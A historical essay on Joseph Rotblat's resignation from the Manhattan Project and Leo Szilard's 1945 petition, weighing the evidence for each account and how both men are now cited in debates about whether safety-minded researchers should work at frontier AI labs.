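# Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project as a precedent for working at frontier AI labs

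## Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb and left the project in December 1944, seven months before the first test. People cite him in arguments over whether those who fear the dangers of AI should work at a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Rotblat joined a dangerous project for a specific reason and quit when that reason no longer applied. Some people think safety researchers at these companies, who try to make AI systems controllable or less dangerous rather than more capable, should be ready to do the same.

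### The project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. British scientists joined it, and General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which opened in 1943 to design and assemble the bombs.

Many of those scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. The fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin, and the German military took over the country's nuclear research when war broke out in September 1939, almost three years before the US Army set up an equivalent. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) points out that from 1939 to 1942 the Americans thought they were the ones who had to catch up.

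Germany gave nuclear research a lower priority after its military setbacks of 1942. Park and colleagues modelled the last German reactor experiment, from April 1945, and calculated that it needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water to sustain a chain reaction, which was more of either than Germany had. They concluded that Germany could not have built a working reactor during the war. Nobody in Britain or America could have known that in 1939. Much of the argument about Rotblat depends on how much they knew by 1944, which is harder to establish.

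### Why he joined

Most of what is known about Rotblat's reasons comes from his own accounts, chiefly "Leaving the Bomb Project", an essay he published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. He had thought of the bomb in early 1939, in Warsaw, after his experiments showed that fission releases neutrons. He tried to forget the idea, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as he wrote in the essay (quoted in The Independent). That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. His worry grew there, partly because he had read a German scientific article that mentioned military uses.

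By the summer he had worked out a justification based on deterrence. According to Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, he reasoned that only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb once he had one. This argument justified an Allied bomb only as long as a German one remained possible, and only if the threat would have worked on Hitler. According to Underwood (2009), in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat later came to think that Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences, and that his own case for working on it had therefore been invalid from the start.

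In 1939, Rotblat was unsure whether he should work on an atomic bomb. In August he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, the physicist who had trained him. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, a script for a public reading, reproduces Rotblat's account of the meeting. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics, but he refused to advise Rotblat on the moral question. He said he would never do such work himself, but Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned alone, and war broke out two days after he reached Liverpool. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland. This convinced Rotblat, and he went to Chadwick and proposed that they start work on a bomb.

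Nobody recruited Rotblat. He believed he was starting the British effort because he did not know that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the same problem in Birmingham. Fifty years later, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, the historian Martin Sherwin asked what had set him apart. One of the reasons Rotblat gave was that starting the work himself had left him feeling more responsible for the bomb than colleagues who had joined at someone else's invitation.

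### From Groves's remark to Christmas Eve

The agreement that brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project in 1943 covered only British subjects. Frisch, Peierls and others took citizenship overnight. A policeman came to Rotblat's lodgings to process a naturalisation application he had never made. Rotblat refused citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland after the war, and the British team sailed without him. About two weeks later, Chadwick cabled him to pack because Groves had agreed to make an exception.

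Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and lived at first with the Chadwicks. His job was to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission. He told Sherwin that the scale of the place almost immediately made him doubt his reason for being there. He reasoned that if the Americans needed this much labour and money and still had not solved the basic design problems, Germany was unlikely to build a bomb while losing a war.

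The incident that people retell happened over dinner at the Chadwicks' in March 1944. According to *Rotblat Account*, the Nuclear Museum's extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat vouches for the general's meaning but not his exact words. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Allies prepared to land in France, and now he heard that the bomb was meant to be used against the Soviets. He was too stunned to answer, and Chadwick, a man of few words, did not challenge the remark.

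Rotblat had thought almost entirely about Germany until the Danish physicist Niels Bohr began talking to him about what would follow the war. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC on Rotblat's radio, and sometimes he stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West.

By his account, Rotblat decided to leave because he learned of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, not because of the dinner or the talks with Bohr. Chadwick, who had by then moved to Washington as head of the British mission, told him this on a visit to Los Alamos in October 1944. In the essay, Rotblat says that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be".

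Sherwin was surprised by the October date and asked whether Rotblat was certain of it, because the Alsos mission, the Allied team that followed the armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research, found its direct evidence only later in the year. Rotblat held to the date and said that British intelligence had known something earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) gives him some support, stating that British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. It also noted that they made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they did hear. Chadwick was certainly sharing intelligence with Rotblat. On an earlier visit, Chadwick had asked him to work out whether Germany could poison London with radioactive material. Rotblat did the calculations and thought it unrealistic.

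### The terms of his exit

As a member of the British mission, Rotblat answered to Chadwick and did not need Oppenheimer's permission to leave, but he did need clearance from the security office. Chadwick was unhappy about the request and expected it to cause trouble with the Americans. A few days later, Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, showed Chadwick a thick dossier on Rotblat.

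The dossier portrayed Rotblat as a spy. According to the agents' reports, he planned to return to England, fly over Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The dossier also claimed that he had left a blank cheque with a contact in Santa Fe to pay for a communist cell. He had indeed been visiting the contact, Elspeth Bobbs, with Chadwick's permission, but the visits still broke a security rule, which left him vulnerable. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he described the visits as a relief from work that was making him miserable. He wrote that he and Bobbs had talked about books, politics, his wife and his plans to return to Poland, but never about the bomb. He guessed that someone had overheard their conversations and garbled them.

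The agents had given dates and places for the supposed conversations, and Rotblat cleared himself by showing that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless. (The FBI tracked Bobbs down in 1950, and she denied the story about the cheque.) But De Silva still made it a condition that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about Tola. He really was worried, because he had heard nothing from her for years. In the spring of 1945 he learned that the Germans had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

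Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving. Before he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, Chadwick helped him load a box with all his research notes and letters onto the train from Washington to New York. The box was missing when Rotblat arrived in New York, and he never saw it again. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* records a suspicion that de Silva took it.

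Rotblat then did not discuss his reasons publicly for forty years, long after any wartime order could have bound him. He told Sherwin that he had not wanted to talk about it. He wrote the essay because the editors of the *Bulletin* asked for it, and because one of them, John Holdren, made it a condition of a favour Rotblat wanted from him. His silence limited what the resignation could have done at the time. Nobody at Los Alamos could follow his example or argue with it, because as far as they knew he had gone home to look for his wife.

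### Why the others stayed

In the essay, Rotblat wondered why so few others left the project when many had joined it mainly out of fear of Germany. He could not discuss the question after announcing that he was leaving, so he drew on earlier conversations and many later ones to answer it.

The most common reason Rotblat heard for staying on the project was curiosity. People wanted to know whether the theory would work, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others accepted that a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives, and they meant to take up the question of the bomb's future once there was peace. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped when the German danger ended, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought that all these scientists had a social conscience, but that most people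 on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how their work was used.

That is a harsh verdict from the one man who left, and it should be checked against the account of someone who stayed. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), Robert Wilson, the American physicist who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, said he could not understand, given everything he believed, why he had not walked away when Germany surrendered. He knew of nobody who had left then or suggested leaving, and he compared himself and his colleagues to automatons running a programme. Curiosity and ambition may have played a part, but Wilson describes something closer to momentum, which could keep even people with plenty of scruples at work. His account also shows how well the cover story for Rotblat's departure had worked. Rotblat had left Wilson's group less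 than five months before the surrender in May 1945, yet Wilson did not think of his departure as a precedent.

Rotblat's list also leaves out ignorance. Groves tried to restrict news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working. Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist, told Sherwin that he was still doing calculations about possible German activity until quite late. Rotblat had a friend in Washington who gave him information. Someone without such a friend could honestly have believed in the German bomb through the winter of 1944. Nobody could still believe in it after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but the work continued for three more months until the bombs fell on Japan.

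### How well the account stands up

Rotblat's account of his departure is weak evidence because he is the only witness, and he wrote it forty years later about a decision that reflects well on him. Four historians and biographers have examined the account, and each found a different problem.

Andrew Brown, a biographer of Rotblat, doubts that he simply resigned. Wellerstein (2012) summarised Brown's argument in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* after hearing him present it. Groves had let French scientists work on the Canadian side of the project. Late in 1944, with Paris free, they wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Groves feared that they would take secrets with them, and Washington and London quarrelled over it. It suited Chadwick to ease the dispute by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat was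 still a Polish citizen. On this reading, he was partly pushed out. Brown also notes Rotblat's caveat about his own account, "All extraneous personal elements are left out", though Rotblat did not regard them as unimportant.

Rotblat dated his decision to leave to October, when Chadwick warned him about the trouble it would cause, and the French row surfaced in December. If the October date is right, he had asked to go before anybody had a motive to push him out, though the date rests on his word. Even if he was pushed, he could still have wanted to leave. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) reports that Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool, where he saw "very obvious advantages" in having someone with Rotblat's experience of the cyclotron. Brown concludes that the departure was far more complicated than the essay makes it, "but no less noble".

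Brown's other correction, which is harder to answer, is that Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics for several years after leaving the bomb project and taught people who he knew would go on to the British weapons programme. He moved into medical physics and worked for disarmament later.

Barton Bernstein, a historian of the bomb, questions whether Rotblat remembered Groves's remark accurately. Rotblat's own accounts differ. In the essay, Groves says that the real purpose of the bomb is to subdue the Soviets. In the version Rotblat told Sherwin four years later, this is only one purpose among others, a much less startling claim. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

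Groves's own testimony supports Rotblat's account. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Groves said under oath that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. His diary also places him at Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have happened. Brown has suggested that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty because Rotblat was a Pole who had refused British citizenship. Bernstein replied that he could not dismiss this idea but was not ready to accept it. Whatever his motive, Groves probably did say something like what Rotblat reported, though the exact wording is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

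In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Robert Norris, a biographer of Groves, showed that the dinner most likely took place during Groves's visit of 25–29 March. Rotblat left in December, so he kept working on the project for eight months after hearing the remark. Norris asked why he stayed if the remark was so terrible.

Rotblat had in effect answered this in a 1998 interview quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat*. He had suspected almost from his arrival that the Germans would fail, but he could not rule out that they would find a shortcut, so he carried on, unhappily, until he knew. When another reader posted that passage, Norris replied that the news about Germany looked like a stronger reason for leaving than anything Groves had said. The essay also says this, after the dinner scene. The popular version, in which a decent man hears a cynical general and walks out, has the order of events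 right but the cause wrong. The gap between Groves's remark and Rotblat's departure shows where Rotblat set his threshold. He kept working despite evidence that his work would serve a purpose he found repugnant and a strong suspicion that the original purpose had gone, and he left only when he was almost certain that it had.

The last problem is that the biographer Martin Underwood found papers from Los Alamos in Rotblat's archive at Churchill College, Cambridge, although Rotblat had written that the box and everything in it disappeared on the train. In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, Underwood (2013) considers how this and other inconsistencies could have come about.

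Some of Rotblat's Los Alamos papers survive, although he said the box he lost held "all my documents." Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research* lists only "a small group of papers" from his work there in 1944, in a series that fills 26 boxes. The library's *United States of America* lists an unsigned memo of May 1944 in which Oppenheimer appoints him to the laboratory's Coordinating Council. Rotblat may have had some papers in his suitcase or received copies later, in which case "all my documents" was an exaggeration. This has no bearing on why he left, but it is a reason to be careful with other details that only he could vouch for, including the October conversation with Chadwick.

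The evidence is fairly solid that Rotblat had doubts from the beginning, asked to leave once he believed there was no German bomb, and left. It does not support the story that he made a clean break over a single point of principle. Rotblat himself claimed less than his admirers claim for him. He ended the essay by saying that, in a similar war, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

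### The only scientist to leave

Writers often call Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, Marnham says that he was the only one to leave Los Alamos when the danger of a Nazi bomb had passed. That narrower claim is the defensible one, because other people left for other reasons. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after a few weeks because he could not stand Groves's security rules. Some of those who opposed using the bomb stayed and objected from inside the project, including Leo Szilard, who organised a petition in Chicago in 1945.

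Rotblat left after five years of work on the bomb, but other physicists refused to work on it at all. Marnham names two leading physicists, Max Born and Lise Meitner, who would have nothing to do with the bomb; Meitner had helped to explain fission. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on the neutron experiments that led to fission, refused on moral grounds. He spent the war teaching physics at Laval University in Quebec City, while Fermi went on to build the first reactor. Wertenstein had told Rotblat in 1939 that he would refuse too.

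Even the narrower claim covers only the departures that historians know about. Rotblat's own reasons were not public until 1985, and if the *Bulletin* had not pressed him for an essay, he might still be known as a physicist who went home because he was worried about his wife. If anyone else left on similar terms and never wrote about it, the records would probably show an equally ordinary reason.

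## Szilard's petition in 1945 and what the dissenters did after the war

Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian physicist, helped start the American bomb project and stayed in it until after the war. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research and urged an American effort. The government promised money for experiments but was slow to pay. According to Lanouette's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Szilard then drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how to make a chain reaction in uranium, and the money soon came.

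From 1942 Szilard was chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the project built its first reactor. Like Rotblat, he had wanted a bomb as a defence against a German one, and by early 1945 he too thought this reason no longer applied. But he stayed and tried to change what the government would do with the bomb.

Chicago was a good place to circulate a petition. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) points out that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to discuss what would come next, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the weapons. A physicist who stayed in Chicago in 1945 was therefore also probably adding much less to the bomb than one who stayed at Los Alamos.

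### The approach to Byrnes

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the danger atomic bombs would pose to the United States after the war. He warned that an enemy could smuggle them into American cities by truck and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

Szilard tried to see the new president, Harry Truman, and in May the White House sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard wanted to discuss international control of nuclear energy. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes was worried about the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe and thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Rotblat remembered Groves expressing a similar idea over dinner a year earlier.

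Byrnes was also Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb. According to *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, a US Army history (Morton, 1990), the committee recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan as soon as possible, on a military target surrounded by other buildings, and without prior warning of what the weapon was.

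### The Franck Report

Ten days later, seven Met Lab scientists argued against a surprise attack in a report to the government. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. They may not have known that the decision they were arguing against had already been made. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, reported the Interim Committee's findings to the laboratory before Franck's group formed. Byers thinks Compton told senior staff about the committee but not its advice.

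In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, because other countries understood the physics and could find uranium. Those countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.) Franck's group concluded that American safety would depend on an international agreement, and that nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

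Franck and colleagues also considered what to do if an international agreement was unlikely. In that case, they argued, the first explosion would start an arms race, and the United States should delay it as long as possible to build up its lead. Their case against an early attack therefore held whether or not an agreement was likely, but their case for a demonstration held only if it was. They acknowledged this. They presented the argument for delay as independent of "any humanitarian considerations", and most of the report is about American security.

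They expected the objection that scientists who had started the project could hardly oppose using the bomb, and they answered that they had built it so quickly because they feared Germany. A military censor inked out the next sentence and softened a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" into one about military tactics.

Compton forwarded the report on 12 June with a covering memo that Byers believes he wrote to blunt its effect. He complained that the group had left out considerations that, as Byers notes, the report did mention. Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence then reviewed the question as a four-man scientific panel. On 16 June they wrote in their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative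 to direct military use", though they also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it.

The panel said it had no special competence in political or military questions, and Oppenheimer later admitted that "we didn't know beans about the military situation". But a demonstration faced serious practical objections. Morton lists the risk of a dud, the small supply of bombs (two by August) and Byrnes's fear that the Japanese would move American prisoners to the announced site. Byrnes's objection applied only to a demonstration in Japan, which Franck's group had not proposed, but the group had no answer to the other two.

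### Two versions of the petition

Szilard turned to a moral argument in the *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945). He told colleagues at other sites that their chance of influencing events might be small, but that scientists should go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bombs in that phase of the war. He reminded them that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protesting could have cost those Germans their lives, while Manhattan Project scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

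Szilard drafted the first version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), on 3 July. Some colleagues objected to the wording, so he rewrote it to win more support. The second version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test, Trinity.

| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Truman | Rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | Rule them out unless Japan has refused surrender terms made public in detail; if it has, weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding |
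| If Japan refuses the terms | The United States might have to re-examine its position | Atomic attacks might become unavoidable in some circumstances |
| Bombing of cities | Condemns "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and likens American raids on Japan to German raids on England | Omits both passages |
| After the war | Warns of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale" | Keeps the warning and adds that America's lead brings an "obligation of restraint" |
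| Signatures | 59 | 70, including Szilard's |

The signers wanted the government to tell Japan what surrender would mean. They did not ask, in either version, for a demonstration or for a warning that the United States had an atomic bomb. On 26 July, before anyone in the White House could have read the petition, the Allies published terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. This arguably met the first request of the 17 July version, though the signers could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough because they left the emperor's future open.

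The 70 signers included Eugene Wigner, a leading theoretical physicist, and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory. Many others were junior chemists, research assistants or biologists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. The other five had agreed that a surprise attack was bad policy but did not join the moral appeal to the president.

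### Oak Ridge and the Chicago poll

Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had a laboratory and a pilot plutonium plant. Howard Gest, a chemist there who signed, later went through the files in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counts two further petitions. Eighteen people signed one that kept Szilard's first version but replaced its final paragraph with a request for convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if Japan refused to surrender. At least 67 signed the other, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction".

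Historians disagree about the size of Szilard's petition because there were three texts, with 70, 18 and 67 signatures. Lanouette counts all three and gives a total of 155. Only the 70 people in Chicago signed the version of 17 July.

Two Oak Ridge chemists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, circulated a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. Parker had written separately to Compton that using the bomb would help tame the "Russian ego".

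Compton wanted a broader measure of opinion and asked Farrington Daniels, a senior administrator at the Met Lab, to poll the scientists there. Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), Daniels reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
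|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
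| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The transcription of Daniels's memo dates the poll to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the poll before the Trinity test, which took place on Monday 16 July. If that is right, the most likely date is Thursday 12 July.

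People have drawn opposite conclusions from the poll, depending on whether they count option 2 as military use or as a demonstration. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added it to option 1 and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Adding option 3 as well gives the 87% that Ptak reports for some kind of military use. *Unexpected Opposition*, an article on the Atomic Archive website, treats that figure as a manipulation. Gest adds options 2 and 3 to get 72% for a demonstration first. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, puts support for a demonstration at over 80%, which requires adding option 4 too.

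The phrase "military demonstration" was ambiguous. It could have meant a strike on an isolated base, but officials also used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. The words "before full use" suggest that option 2 already involved some use of the bomb, but it was also the only choice for someone who wanted a harmless explosion on Japanese soil. An official could have described Hiroshima as a military demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Compton told Washington that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used no more drastically than necessary.

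The answers at either extreme are easier to interpret. Only 23 of the 150 would have let the military use the bomb however it judged best, and only 19 chose an option that ruled out military use during the war.

### What the Army did with the petition

At Los Alamos, Szilard relied on Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, to circulate the petition. Oppenheimer persuaded Teller that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and Teller did not circulate it. Teller later said he was ashamed that he had let Oppenheimer talk him out of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Gest mentions evidence, found by the historian Martin Sherwin, that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the bomb was nearly ready.

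Groves had distrusted Szilard for years. According to *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987), he once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Stimson stopped him. On 4 July 1945, the day after Szilard finished the first version of his petition, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) explains that Groves could have brought a charge under the Espionage Act if Szilard had disclosed secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Groves did not mention the petition in his letter, so he may have been pursuing an older grudge.

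Szilard gave the final petition to Compton on 19 July, with one signed copy in a sealed envelope for the president's mail. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July and recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments". Groves kept them until 1 August and then sent them to Stimson's office, where they went into a secret file. Truman did not see the petition before the Hiroshima bombing on 6 August.

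In a 1946 memorandum, the Interim Committee's secretary, Captain Gordon Arneson, explained why nobody had sent the petition on. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to give their views through the scientific panel. This was a weak defence, since the panel had rejected the Franck Report and Compton, one of its members, had forwarded that report with a hostile note.

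Faster delivery would probably not have changed the outcome. Byers cites historians who think Truman made his decision on 1 June. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, did reach Truman. Bard had dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to give no warning, and he resigned on 1 July. According to a 1958 article that Gest quotes, he then told Truman in person that a full invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the matter carefully. Gest thinks the momentum behind the bomb was too great by then for a petition to stop it.

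After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves had it reclassified as secret, and an officer wrote to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not begin to release it until the late 1950s.

The Army also kept track of the signers. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the 17 July petition, found two undated lists filed with it, which he thinks officials drew up in late 1945 and late 1946. The lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Dannen infers that they were used to punish people administratively. The Nuclear Museum writes that few signers kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get clearance and others objected to the work, but it names no cases. Many people would have left a wartime project in 1945 and 1946 anyway, so the lists are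 only weak evidence of retaliation. At least one signer, Wigner, remained in official favour and advised the National Academy of Sciences on civil defence.

### Did the signers oppose the bomb?

The historian Peter Kirstein argues in "False Dissenters: Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb" that the petitioners objected to how the United States would use the bomb, not to its use as such. He blames Compton and other officials for starting the myth of outright opposition, and he thinks Szilard did not depart significantly from government policy. He also finds no evidence that the signers were purged.

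The text supports the first part of his case. Both versions of the petition allowed atomic attacks if Japan refused to surrender on announced terms, and the Franck Report allowed use under its own conditions. The 70 signers therefore did not rule out every use of the bomb.

But Kirstein goes too far when he calls the two versions "strikingly similar". In the first, Szilard asked Truman to rule out the bomb for the present phase of the war, and even a Japanese refusal would only have reopened the question. In the second, he told Truman in advance what would make an attack permissible. Truman would have had to change the plan to meet that condition, because the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, whereas the signers wanted the government to publish detailed terms and wait for an answer.

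The petition also doesn't fully reflect what each signer believed. Szilard told Compton that some of them favoured early use because a delay might make other countries suspicious, while others wanted to put off even a demonstration until the United States had decided on its arms-control policy. His own objection seems to have gone further than the petition's. In a 1960 interview quoted by Byers, he said that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was "just as immoral" as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated. He may have been firmer in hindsight, but his cover letter of July 1945 already based the case on morality.

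### After the war

Szilard had more success once he could argue in public. In the autumn of 1945 he rallied scientists to lobby Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. John Simpson, a young Met Lab physicist who had signed the petition, testified before the Senate's special committee. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, although *Scientists and Politicians*, an account of the campaign, notes that the law also created a military body that weakened the commission's independence from the Pentagon. The scientists' lobbying is well documented, but its effect on the outcome is harder to establish.

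Franck, Szilard and others in Chicago also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which asked Rotblat for his essay forty years later. Szilard kept trying to reach people in power. He met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960, and Lanouette credits him with winning Khrushchev's agreement to a hotline between Moscow and Washington. Bernstein, who used Szilard's notes of the meeting, says only that the two men discussed the idea. He judges that Szilard had minimal influence on the Kennedy administration.

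In 1961 Szilard tried another petition, asking members of the National Academy of Sciences to condemn Kennedy's policies after the failed invasion of Cuba. Only a sixth signed, and Franck told him that scientists endangered their influence when they spoke as a group on matters outside their profession. Szilard gave up on petitions after that. The next year he founded the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who supported arms control.

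Rotblat moved away from nuclear physics only slowly after resigning from the Manhattan Project. Underwood, in *Joseph Rotblat's return to Liverpool University*, shows that between 1945 and 1950 Rotblat worked on the university's cyclotron and a graphite pile and chaired two national panels on nuclear research. During those years he also taught physicists who were going to join the British atomic programme. He gradually turned to medical uses of radiation, including tests of thyroid disease with radioactive iodine, and moved to St Bartholomew's medical college in London in 1950. In the late 1940s he also helped organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained nuclear energy to the British public.

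Rotblat and Szilard both took part in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat helped found the conferences, and Szilard attended the first one, held in Canada in July 1957. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another co-founder, wanted to turn Pugwash into a mass movement, but Szilard argued for keeping the talks private among scientists, and his view prevailed. Rotblat later led Pugwash, and he and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

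The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Rotblat and Pugwash shared, honoured decades of effort whose results are harder to document. Pugwash gave American and Soviet scientists a way to talk when official relations were poor, and people often credit it with helping to make arms-control treaties possible. Because the talks were private, it is hard to tell which ideas reached governments through them and which would have got there anyway. Rotblat's resignation cannot have done much for the movement's reputation in its first 28 years, since he did not explain publicly until 1985 why he had left Los Alamos.

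## How both stories came into the debate over working at AI labs

Writers on AI who cite Rotblat or Szilard tend to be arguing about arms races or about what scientists in general owe to society. The arguments in 2025 and 2026 about whether to work at a frontier AI lab came mostly from people who cited neither man, even when they acted much as one of them had.

### Who cites the two men

The 2024 Nobel Prizes honoured both AI research and Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper, who studies how neural networks work, presents Rotblat as a model for scientists who want to use their talent without losing sight of their values. Cooper quotes Rotblat's remark that when you are absorbed in such work, you "forget that you are a human being" and look for a justification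 afterwards. Cooper thinks this describes AI research today.

Cooper then compares Rotblat to two people in AI, Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI in 2023, and Suchir Balaji, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Both left over the use of copyrighted work to train AI models, a very different concern from the fear of extinction that drives the present argument. Cooper's third example is Meredith Whittaker, who spoke out at a Google staff meeting in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help with drone targeting and surveillance. Cooper likens her to Lise Meitner, who refused to join the Manhattan Project. But Whittaker already worked for Google and objected from inside with her colleagues, so Szilard is the closer match. Google eventually dropped the project, as they had wanted.

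Cooper concludes that because scientists care how people will remember them, society should honour those who think about the consequences of their work. Cooper's account is slightly neater than Rotblat's actual life, since it has him turning to medical physics after the war and leaves out his years of nuclear research in Liverpool.

In 2025 the US Department of Energy used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues against this. It says Szilard urged Truman not to use the bomb on Japan, which fits the first draft of his petition better than the version he submitted. It describes Rotblat as the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. It concludes that governments should stop racing and work together to democratise and demilitarise technology. Because the article cites both men with approval,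 it leaves open whether a lab researcher who agrees with it should resign or organise a petition.

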